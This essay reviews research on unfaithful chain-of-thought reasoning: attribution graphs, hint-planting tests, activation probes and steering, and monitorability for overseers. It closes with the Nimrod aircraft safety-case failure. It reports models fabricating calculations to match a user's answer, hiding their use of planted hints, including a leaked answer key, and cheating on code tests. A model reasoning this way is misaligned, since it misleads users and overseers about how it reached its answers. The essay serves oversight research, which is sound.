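Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, suggest a way to use a single arguer without judging the quality of its arguments. A person questions the model but counts in its favour only checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose a model says that a conference schedule meets all 50 of its requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. The organizer picks requirements at random and checks them against the records. If the schedule breaks ten of them, each check has a 20% chance of finding a problem, however well the model argues, and the chance of missing all ten falls below 5% after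 14 checks. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, getting below 5% would take 149 random checks, so the organizer would do better to go through all 50 requirements.

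## A language model that worked backward from the user's answer

In the debate experiments, researchers told each model which side to argue. A model can also take its conclusion from the person asking the question, and a reader may not realize that it did.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, worked backward from a user's answer. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine, at least not directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by 5, and got 4.

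The cosine is actually about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, and five times that is about 3.78. According to *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an essay about the research, a version of the question without the user's answer also told the model to round the result down, which would make the right answer 3. (Oddly, the user would be right if the angle were in degrees. The cosine is then about 0.92, and five times that rounds down to 4.)

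A language model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. It is *faithful* if it reports the process that produced the answer. This one was unfaithful because it showed a calculation from the cosine to 4, when the model had started from 4 and divided by 5 to find what the cosine would have to be.

### Tracing the backward step

Nobody could have told this from the text alone. Lindsey and colleagues found it with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the internal activity that led a model to write a particular word or digit. They make one roughly like this:

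1. They train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. It is built from millions of *features*, units that often respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6.
2. They run a prompt through this network and record which features are active, and how strongly each one affects later features and the output.
3. They remove the minor influences and group features with related meanings. What remains is the graph.
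4. They go back to the original model, turn some of the features up or down, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters because the second network, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls a "replacement model", is only an approximation. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

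In the graph for the cosine question, the 0.8 depended on the 4 the user had suggested. Features for 4 and 5 fed into features for dividing by 5, then into features for 4/5 = 0.8, and then into features that make the model write an 8.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this in two ways. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, the model consistently wrote a chain of thought that ended at the new answer.

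A user who wanted an independent check of their answer therefore learned nothing from the model's agreement. If the model reaches the user's answer whether or not that answer is right, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### A real calculation and a plain guess

The same model actually did the calculation on a very similar problem, which used the square root of 0.64 instead of a cosine. The intermediate result was again 0.8, but this time the graph showed the model working out that the square root of 64 is 8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer here too, the response sometimes included second-guessing but always ended with the right answer.

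Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the cosine without suggesting an answer. The model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* gives its answer as −0.8939, which is wrong even in sign. The researchers saw no trace of a calculation in the graph and call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out a computation their method missed. For instance, the model might favour numbers near 1 or −1 because most cosines of random angles are close to one or the other.

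Anyone with a calculator could catch both false cosines in a few seconds. But the user, who most needs to check the backward calculation, is less likely to do so because it agrees with their answer. A plain guess would usually disagree, giving them a reason to check.

Dividing 4 by 5 was a good step in a backward search, but a mathematician would still have had to prove that the cosine was 0.8. The model wrote the value down as if it were already known. It was reasonable for the model to consider the user's answer, since people who work something out by hand are often right. But it could have written that it couldn't calculate the cosine, and that the user's answer would require it to be 0.8. That would have been honest and would have shown the user what to check.

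A model can give an unfaithful explanation without working backward. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph showed instead that one part of the model estimated that the sum was near 92, another worked out that it ended in 5, and the two results combined to give 95. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic in a different way. Carrying the 1 isn't how the model got the answer, but it is a valid method that anyone can check. Honest experts in debates are often in a similar position, giving valid arguments that differ from how they reached their conclusions.

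### What the graphs leave out

The cosine case is good evidence that this can happen, but it is a single example that the researchers designed to test for it. They already had a clear guess about what they would find, and auditing a model without one would be harder.

Their method also gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, it captures a small part of what the model does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, whereas a modern chain of thought can run to thousands.

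The biggest gap is that nobody knows why the model used the hint. A mechanism called *attention* moves information from one part of the text to another, such as from the user's 4 to the place where the model writes the cosine. The graphs don't trace what caused the attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to flattering the user, or to using hints in general, might be involved, but they couldn't see any.

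### Writing toward a rhyme

The same researchers found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backward in a harmless setting. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then choose something that rhymed. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method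 may have missed some plans.

So the model chose the end of the line first and then found words to lead up to it, much as it started from the 4 and found a cosine that would produce it. The poem misleads nobody, because a line of verse doesn't imply that its last word was chosen last, and a reader can judge the rhyme without knowing how the poet found it. The chain of thought, however, falsely presented 0.8 as the value of a cosine.

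### Planting a hint

Attribution graphs take too long to show how often models work backward from a hint. Most researchers use a cheaper test that looks only at the text:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have a judge, usually another AI model, read the chain of thought and decide whether it admits using the hint.

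The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who tested six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed using it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and similar hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The models changed their answer to match a written hint 10,276 times and acknowledged this in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it wasn't clearly higher for larger models.

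The kind of hint and the scoring method both made a big difference. In the stricter method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The looser method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and counted any match as an admission. Three other AI judges then decided the remaining cases.

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Admitted (stricter) | Admitted (looser) |
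|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By the stricter method, models were least open about the two hints that relied on social pressure, which are also the closest to the cosine case. But one of these, the professor's opinion, ranks second-lowest for openness by the stricter method and highest by the looser one. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judges disagreed about whether the models had relied on the professor's opinion.

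In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) argues from such disagreements that faithfulness isn't an objective property of a model that one number can capture. That may be slightly too strong, since whether a model mentioned the professor and whether it relied on the professor are different questions. But a single published rate means little unless the reader knows which question the judge was answering. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young thinks the difference is probably due to more explicit hints, a different judge and perhaps an updated version of the model.

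Some of the models that didn't mention the hint may not have used it, because models sometimes change their answers by chance. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It changed 186 answers, which is a rough upper limit on the number of changes due to chance. If chance caused 186 of the 650 changes in the table's first row, the models admitted using the hint in about half of the rest, compared with 35.5% of all 650.

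An overseer or user who reads only a model's final answer usually won't learn about the hint. By a simple keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers to users. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but it could also be ordinary brevity, because a final answer leaves out most of what came before it.

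These tests may underestimate the problem when a hint is right. According to Young, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but less than 2% of helpful ones. A model may be more likely to mention a hint that conflicts with its own reasoning.

Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still change their answers to match planted hints, though less often when the hints are wrong than when they are right. Many now show only a summary of their reasoning, so how often it mentions using the hints isn't directly comparable with the rates for older models.

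### What silence tells an overseer

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model took its answer from a leaked answer key, then reads the chain of thought and finds no mention of the key. Suppose also that a model that didn't use the key would never mention it. If the model admits using hints 25% of the time, it would omit the key in 75% of the cases where it used it, so the omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 and lowers the overseer's estimate only to 43%. If the model admits using hints 89.9% of the time, the omission lowers the estimate to about 9%.

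A low admission rate is therefore a good reason not to be reassured when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. But it doesn't mean that most chains of thought are false, because the rate covers only the cases in which a hint changed the answer. In Young's experiment, models switched to a written hint's answer without admitting it in about 10% of all the runs with such a hint, and most questions that people ask don't contain a planted answer.

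A chain of thought that leaves out a hint can still have helped produce the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) point out that a hint can affect what a model writes, which then affects its answer, without the model mentioning the hint. They also found that letting models use more computation raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. An earlier version of the paper (2025) makes the more general point that no short text could report everything that happens in a model, because so much of it happens in parallel.

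This defence of the models is fair, but it is less reassuring to an overseer. The paid arguer with the two boxes didn't write anything false either. If a model doesn't mention that it saw the answer key, a reader will overestimate its ability to solve the problem, even if every sentence it wrote is true.

How much a model leaves out seems to depend on whether it needs to write things down. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of the chain of thought as scratch paper. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything, so there is no particular reason for the hint to appear. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes an experiment with harder clues, including a fake record of a software change that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

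METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen model on mathematics problems they couldn't solve without a clue. It counted a chain of thought as faithful if it either admitted using the clue or showed the main steps of working out the clue. A model that claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream would still pass if it wrote out the calculation. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three possible failures.

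A model can easily divide 4 by 5 without writing it down, so the cosine case is the kind where METR would expect the chain of thought to be least informative. If the user's hint had needed several steps of arithmetic, the model would probably have written them out.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the chains of thought without seeing the clues and guess whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 26. That is strong evidence, but if only 1% of answers came from a clue, about four in five flags would still be false alarms. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get models to rely on the clues consistently, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more. The problems were also too hard for the models, so a correct answer without a convincing solution would have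 stood out, whereas in the cosine case only one number was wrong.

Researchers can look for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X. Sometimes a model answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something like this in about 7% of pairs. As with Wells's treatment of different studies, readers can see the bias only by comparing the responses.

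That approach works only for questions that come in matching pairs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a more general way to find such cases by changing details of a prompt and checking whether the model's explanation predicts the model's behavior. Some of the explanations it found made no false claims but left out an important part of the decision.

Reading the text more carefully won't always help. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) gives an example in which a model switched to the answer suggested by a hint and justified it without mentioning the hint. An AI monitor that read the chain of thought did not flag the answer, but a detector that measured the model's internal activity correctly did.

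## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

Understanding a single attribution graph takes hours, so nobody can study every answer this way. A quicker method checks only whether a model already leans towards an answer before it starts to reason in writing. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used this method in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* to look for *pre-committed answers*, meaning answers settled inside a model before it writes its chain of thought.

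They tested five small open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to judge whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism (such as Ralph speaking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima), whether a statement fitted a short logic puzzle, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

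### Reading the answer early

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Cox and colleagues built theirs like this:

1. Give the model 500 questions and record whether it ends up answering yes or no.
2. For each question, save the activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step", the last point before the reasoning starts.
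3. Average the activations for the yes answers, do the same for the no answers, and subtract. This gives a direction that points from "no" towards "yes".
4. Score 500 new questions by how closely their activations line up with that direction.

They measure how well this works by its *AUC*, the probability that a question the model goes on to answer "yes" gets a higher score than one it goes on to answer "no". A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The accuracy figures below are averages over the five models.

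| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Social acceptability | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sport | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logic puzzles | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.69–0.88 |

The probes' AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The probes were almost perfect on anachronisms and social questions, where the written reasoning barely improved average accuracy. They did worst on the logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the answers to these puzzles while they write.

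That is plausible, but the figures don't fully fit it. Reasoning helped almost as much on sport, where the probes still did well. Among the logic results, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 percentage points from reasoning and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Perhaps the smaller model was partly guessing, and no probe can predict a guess, whether or not the model uses its reasoning.

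Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed at most 20% of the answers it had got right. The researchers then had GPT-5 make small edits to the original reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer. On anachronisms, the models followed the edited reasoning 52–78% of the time. So the models usually didn't need the written reasoning to reach their answer, but contrary reasoning could still change it. In gRR's terms, a pre-committed answer is often more of a candidate than a bottom line.

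### Pushing towards the other answer

A probe can predict an answer without having found what causes it. Anyone who reads the sentence about Iwo Jima can predict that a competent model will object to the iPhone, and the probe may only be detecting that the model has noticed the iPhone. To test for a cause, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations towards the wrong answer, a technique called *steering*. While the model wrote, they replaced its activations x at one layer with

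x + αw,

where w is the probe's direction from no to yes, and α sets how hard to push and which way.

This often flipped the answer. On one question, a model normally stated a true premise about the footballer Lionel Messi and answered correctly. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*, because the conclusion follows from a premise the model invented.

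In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but don't support the conclusion. One question described a fruit stand where limes are the cheapest fruit, and asked about the statement that limes are the cheapest. The steered model wrote that limes are the cheapest, but then called the statement implausible.

Steering a model hard enough in any direction might disrupt its reasoning, so Cox and colleagues also steered in random directions, by the same amount and at right angles to w. This flipped answers too, at a rate that generally levelled off around 50%, as one would expect if the model were guessing. Steering along w flipped more answers in every combination, and the gap was widest in the largest models, which were less affected by random steering. General disruption therefore can't explain the whole effect.

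It does seem to explain part of it. GPT-5-mini sorted the flipped answers by whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200, it found 47 with only invented premises, 40 with only an unsupported conclusion, and 108 with both faults. Reasoning with both faults became more common as the push got stronger. (When GPT-5-mini sorted the same sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.)

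The random directions also can't rule out a simpler explanation. The researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may just have made the word "yes" more likely at that point. In that case, the model with the limes would have reasoned normally and gone wrong only in its final answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the final answer in future experiments.

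Invented premises are harder to explain this way because they appear earlier in the text. But once the model has written that Messi plays basketball, that sentence may lead to the wrong answer, as the doctored reasoning did. The experiments are good evidence that w affects both the reasoning and the answer, but they don't show that the model's early leaning usually does the same without intervention.

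### What a checker can still catch

If a model gets a question with a definite answer wrong, its reasoning must contain a false premise or a bad step, no matter when it settled on the answer. GPT-5-mini labelled the other five answers in the sample as sound, but those labels are presumably wrong. Cox and colleagues had also told GPT-5-mini the right answers, an advantage that an overseer normally lacks.

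An overseer can use a chain of thought as an argument, by checking its premises and steps, or as a record of how the model reached its answer. Reasoning written to fit an earlier answer may still be a good argument. An overseer who only wants to know whether limes are the cheapest fruit doesn't need a record. But the overseer can't learn by checking the argument whether a hint swayed the model, or whether the model would judge another college applicant by the same standard.

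Checking an argument also helps less when the argument isn't a proof. Whether an action is socially acceptable usually depends on considerations on both sides, and a model that already leans one way could list only those that favour its answer, all of them true, like the arguer with the two boxes. On the social questions, the models were right about 86% of the time with or without reasoning, so the presence of reasons was no ground for trusting an answer more.

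### Reading activations instead of text

If a model's written reasoning is a poor record, an overseer might do better to look at its activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the two in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions for three open models and tried to tell which answers the hint had changed and which would have been the same without it. They left out any reasoning that openly mentioned an expert's hint or a hint in the question's metadata.

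A probe that read the activations before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the entire chain of thought. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for the Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one for Llama.

This comparison somewhat favours the probes. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained them on thousands of labelled examples with the same kinds of hint, whereas GPT-5-nano got only a description of the task. A stronger reader might close the gap. The probes may also do worse outside multiple-choice tests, because in other settings nobody knows in advance what kind of influence to look for.

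They then tested the probes on the harder task of identifying, among all the questions with hints, those where the model was about to follow the hint. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width and an overseer accepts false alarms on 10% of the other questions, the probes would catch about 23% to 51% of the questions where the model follows the hint, and a flag would have a likelihood ratio of roughly 2 to 5. Such a flag could help an overseer decide which answers to examine more closely, but it would not be enough to reject an answer.

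In one test on Qwen-3-8B, a probe identified the option favoured by the hint with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell to near chance (25%) halfway through, then rose to 95% by the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint as it prepared to answer, although its text never mentioned the hint.

### Models trained to reason

Companies train *reasoning models* by rewarding correct answers that come after a long chain of thought. This training might make the chain of thought affect the answer more than it did in the five models above, which were trained mainly to follow instructions. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe had an AUC above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, steering changed only slightly more answers than random pushes did.

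Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a very different result with two other small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to use a software tool. Probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the models had written any reasoning. At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and whether it pushed toward or away from using the tool. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

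In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play the song. When the researchers steered it towards using a tool, it noted that the request wasn't about volume but still concluded that it should set the volume to 100. On the test where steering most often made this model use a tool, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the decisions that steering had changed. In 53 of these, they judged that the model had invented facts or intentions to justify its choice.

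These results may not conflict with the result for GPT-OSS 20B. Esakkiraja and colleagues left that model out of their own steering tests because its architecture requires a different steering technique. Its resistance to steering may therefore reflect the steering technique used rather than a greater reliance on written reasoning.

### Questions too hard to answer at once

The difficulty of the question seems to matter a lot. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on one test that mostly requires recalling facts and another of graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by asking another AI model that had read only the text so far.

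On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the model's final answer accurately almost from the start, well before a reader could tell what it would be. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from beginning to end. In one of these, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*.

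On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, as expected if the model was working out its answer in the text. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch between the probe and the reader, with 0 meaning that both improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its text didn't fully match its activations even on the hard questions.

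Backtracking and sudden realizations were about half as common in the responses where the probe was confident throughout. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it had changed its mind, it usually seems to have been unsure. In a question about Python, for example, the probe predicted the wrong answer until the model noted that the question concerned a newer version of the language.

It can be hard to tell in advance which questions will make a model depend on its written reasoning. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step of a model's reasoning, cut off the rest, and measured how far its confidence in the right answer fell. On one set of logic problems, Gemma 2 9B was 99% accurate, and corrupting its reasoning raised its average confidence in the right answer. The same model gained 24 points from reasoning on the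 logic puzzles described earlier.

Even when a model needs its reasoning, it may not need all of it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only cases where reasoning made a model much more confident. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence and made the model answer. A single sentence usually took the model from uncertainty to its final answer. That sentence came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% for GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the test.

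Altering a fifth of the numbers up to that point left GPT-OSS 20B's answer unchanged in 61% of runs on competition mathematics problems. Altering a fifth of the later numbers left it unchanged in 95%. The later text often included rechecking, which had almost no effect on the answer. I wouldn't

 conclude from this that the checks were fake. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer alone, and if one had found a mistake and changed the answer, the method would probably have located the decisive sentence there instead.

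In theory, too, hard problems force a model to use its text. A model passes its activations through a fixed number of layers before it writes each word, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row. A longer calculation has to go through the text, where earlier words can store intermediate results. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives an algorithm for calculating an upper limit on how many steps a model can take without readable text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a related measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in open models in recent years.

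This protects an overseer only when a problem needs more steps than the model can take silently, and more capable models may need fewer written steps for the same problem. Boppana and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the recall questions and could generally read the final answer earlier in larger models. New designs could also let models take more steps silently. For example, a model that ran its activations through the same 50 layers four times before writing each word could take about 200 steps in a row instead of 50.

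Something like this may already be happening in leading models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought can be monitored. OpenAI added that the model could do a much wider range of tasks with no chain of thought. Press reports suggested that Astra uses a looped design, which OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative.

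These findings come mostly from the companies' own private tests. Outside researchers can't repeat the probing experiments unless a company gives them access to a model's activations. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers at least let qualified outsiders see the full chain of thought and relevant details of the model's design.

### Training a model to use its text

Developers could also train models so that their answers depend more on what they write. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

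- *Sufficiency*: the chain of thought is enough to predict the answer.
- *Completeness*: for someone who has the chain of thought, the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer.
- *Necessity*: changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

Reasoning written to fit a settled answer may be clear and sufficient to support that answer, but it isn't necessary for reaching it. If a hint affects the answer and the reasoning leaves it out, the reasoning is incomplete.

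Ordinary training with rewards lets a model learn shortcuts that lead straight from the prompt to the answer. Jia and colleagues tried four remedies. In the most consistent one, only the words in the chain of thought contribute directly to each update of the model. They tested it on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. With the remedy, it mentioned the guess much more often and did better on problems where the guess was wrong.

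The method didn't always make models behave better. In a code-repair task, models learned to cheat by writing down the expected results of the tests they could see. They still cheated after the new training, but their reasoning revealed it far more often. Another model, trained on mathematics problems without hints, followed wrong hints about as often as an ordinarily trained one, but its text reflected the hint about 90% of the time by a loose measure. This still helps an overseer, who can reject an answer once the cheating is visible.

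It is less clear whether such training improves faithfulness in general. One of Jia and colleagues' measures of necessity ranked two models in the wrong order, judging by how often each admitted to following a hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also warns that improving one measure of faithfulness may not improve others.

### Faithful but motivated

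Even if this kind of training worked perfectly, and a model's text always recorded how it reached its answer, the reasoning could still be biased. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, distinguish unfaithful explanations from *motivated reasoning*, which works towards a wanted conclusion by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it.

Dana, who wanted to keep the $20, could have written down each thought about the foolish seller and the wet newspapers as it occurred, and this would have been an accurate record of motivated reasoning. By contrast, when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, its explanation was unfaithful, but there was no sign that it had favoured a particular answer.

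The completeness condition wouldn't expose a bias like Dana's. It tests whether something in the prompt affects the answer without passing through the text, and a preference the model picked up in training isn't in the prompt. The model could weigh every consideration in writing and still give too much weight to the ones it favours.

Howe and Carroll found that reading a model's reasoning could lead a weak judge to accept an answer it had rejected when shown the answer alone. An overseer using a weak judge could therefore have it assess each answer before and after reading the reasoning, and send the case to a stronger judge if the verdict changes.

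## Safety cases written to show that a system is safe

An overseer deciding whether people may use a dangerous machine usually has to rely on the company that built it, because nobody else knows the machine as well. In many industries, the company sets out its reasons for considering the machine safe in a *safety case*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, the British judge Charles Haddon-Cave quotes the military definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular use and environment. Standards for railways and cars also require safety cases, and regulators increasingly want them for medical devices, as Hobbs notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015).

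For an aircraft, engineers might build one like this:

1. State the main claim and where it applies: this aircraft is acceptably safe for patrols at sea.
2. Split it into claims that would together be enough, such as that the engineers have found every serious hazard and that they have reduced each one to an acceptable level.
3. Split these again. One of the smaller claims might be that leaking fuel can't reach anything hot enough to ignite it.
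4. Attach evidence to each of the smallest claims, such as a test result or a maintenance record.
5. Give the whole argument to the regulator, or to whoever else has to decide.

This is a backward search, and engineers tend to draw the finished case as a tree with the main claim at the top. But they can't check that they have found every serious hazard the way a mathematician can check that a proof has no gaps, because there is no complete list to compare theirs with. Someone who already believes the aircraft is safe may stop looking too early, and the company can't sell or fly the aircraft unless it is judged safe.

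### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and then reached a hot-air duct. The crew couldn't get to that part of the aircraft, which had no system for putting out fires.

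The hot duct dated from about 1969. British Aerospace extended it in about 1979 and fitted permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. These design flaws had gone unnoticed for years when the Ministry of Defence began to require safety cases for its aircraft. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems, the successor to the company that had built the Nimrod, wrote the first two parts of the safety case, and a project team at the ministry wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

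Haddon-Cave found that most people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They came to treat the safety case as paperwork.

The 30 years were some evidence, but less than they seemed. If a flaw destroys one aircraft in a fleet every 50 years on average, the fleet still has about a 55% chance of going 30 years without losing one to it. The aircraft had also changed during that time, and from the late 1990s the RAF flew it harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. There had been warnings too, with fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a burst duct on another Nimrod in November 2004.

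When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, and Hazard H73, the risk that the hot duct would start a fire, was in both. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE Systems deliberately kept the scale of these gaps from its customer and, at meetings in 2004, let the ministry and QinetiQ think that the job was complete.

The ministry's team then graded the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Its leader, Baber, later said that the team had rated an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable", Army Technology reports. A higher rating would have required further action. A fire there would almost certainly have been catastrophic, so the grade presumably depended on the low estimate of its probability.

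QinetiQ should have caught this, but it sent someone poorly briefed to the main handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and later signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the reports. The ministry's team hadn't read them carefully either. A signature is no evidence of safety (its likelihood ratio is 1) if the signer would have signed whatever the reports contained.

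The hired arguer with the two boxes misled people by leaving signs off the sheet. BAE Systems also left things out at the meetings, but a careful reader of its reports could apparently have seen how much work remained. The disclosure didn't help because nobody whose job was to check the argument did so. BAE Systems later accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologized in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

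### Looking for safety or for danger

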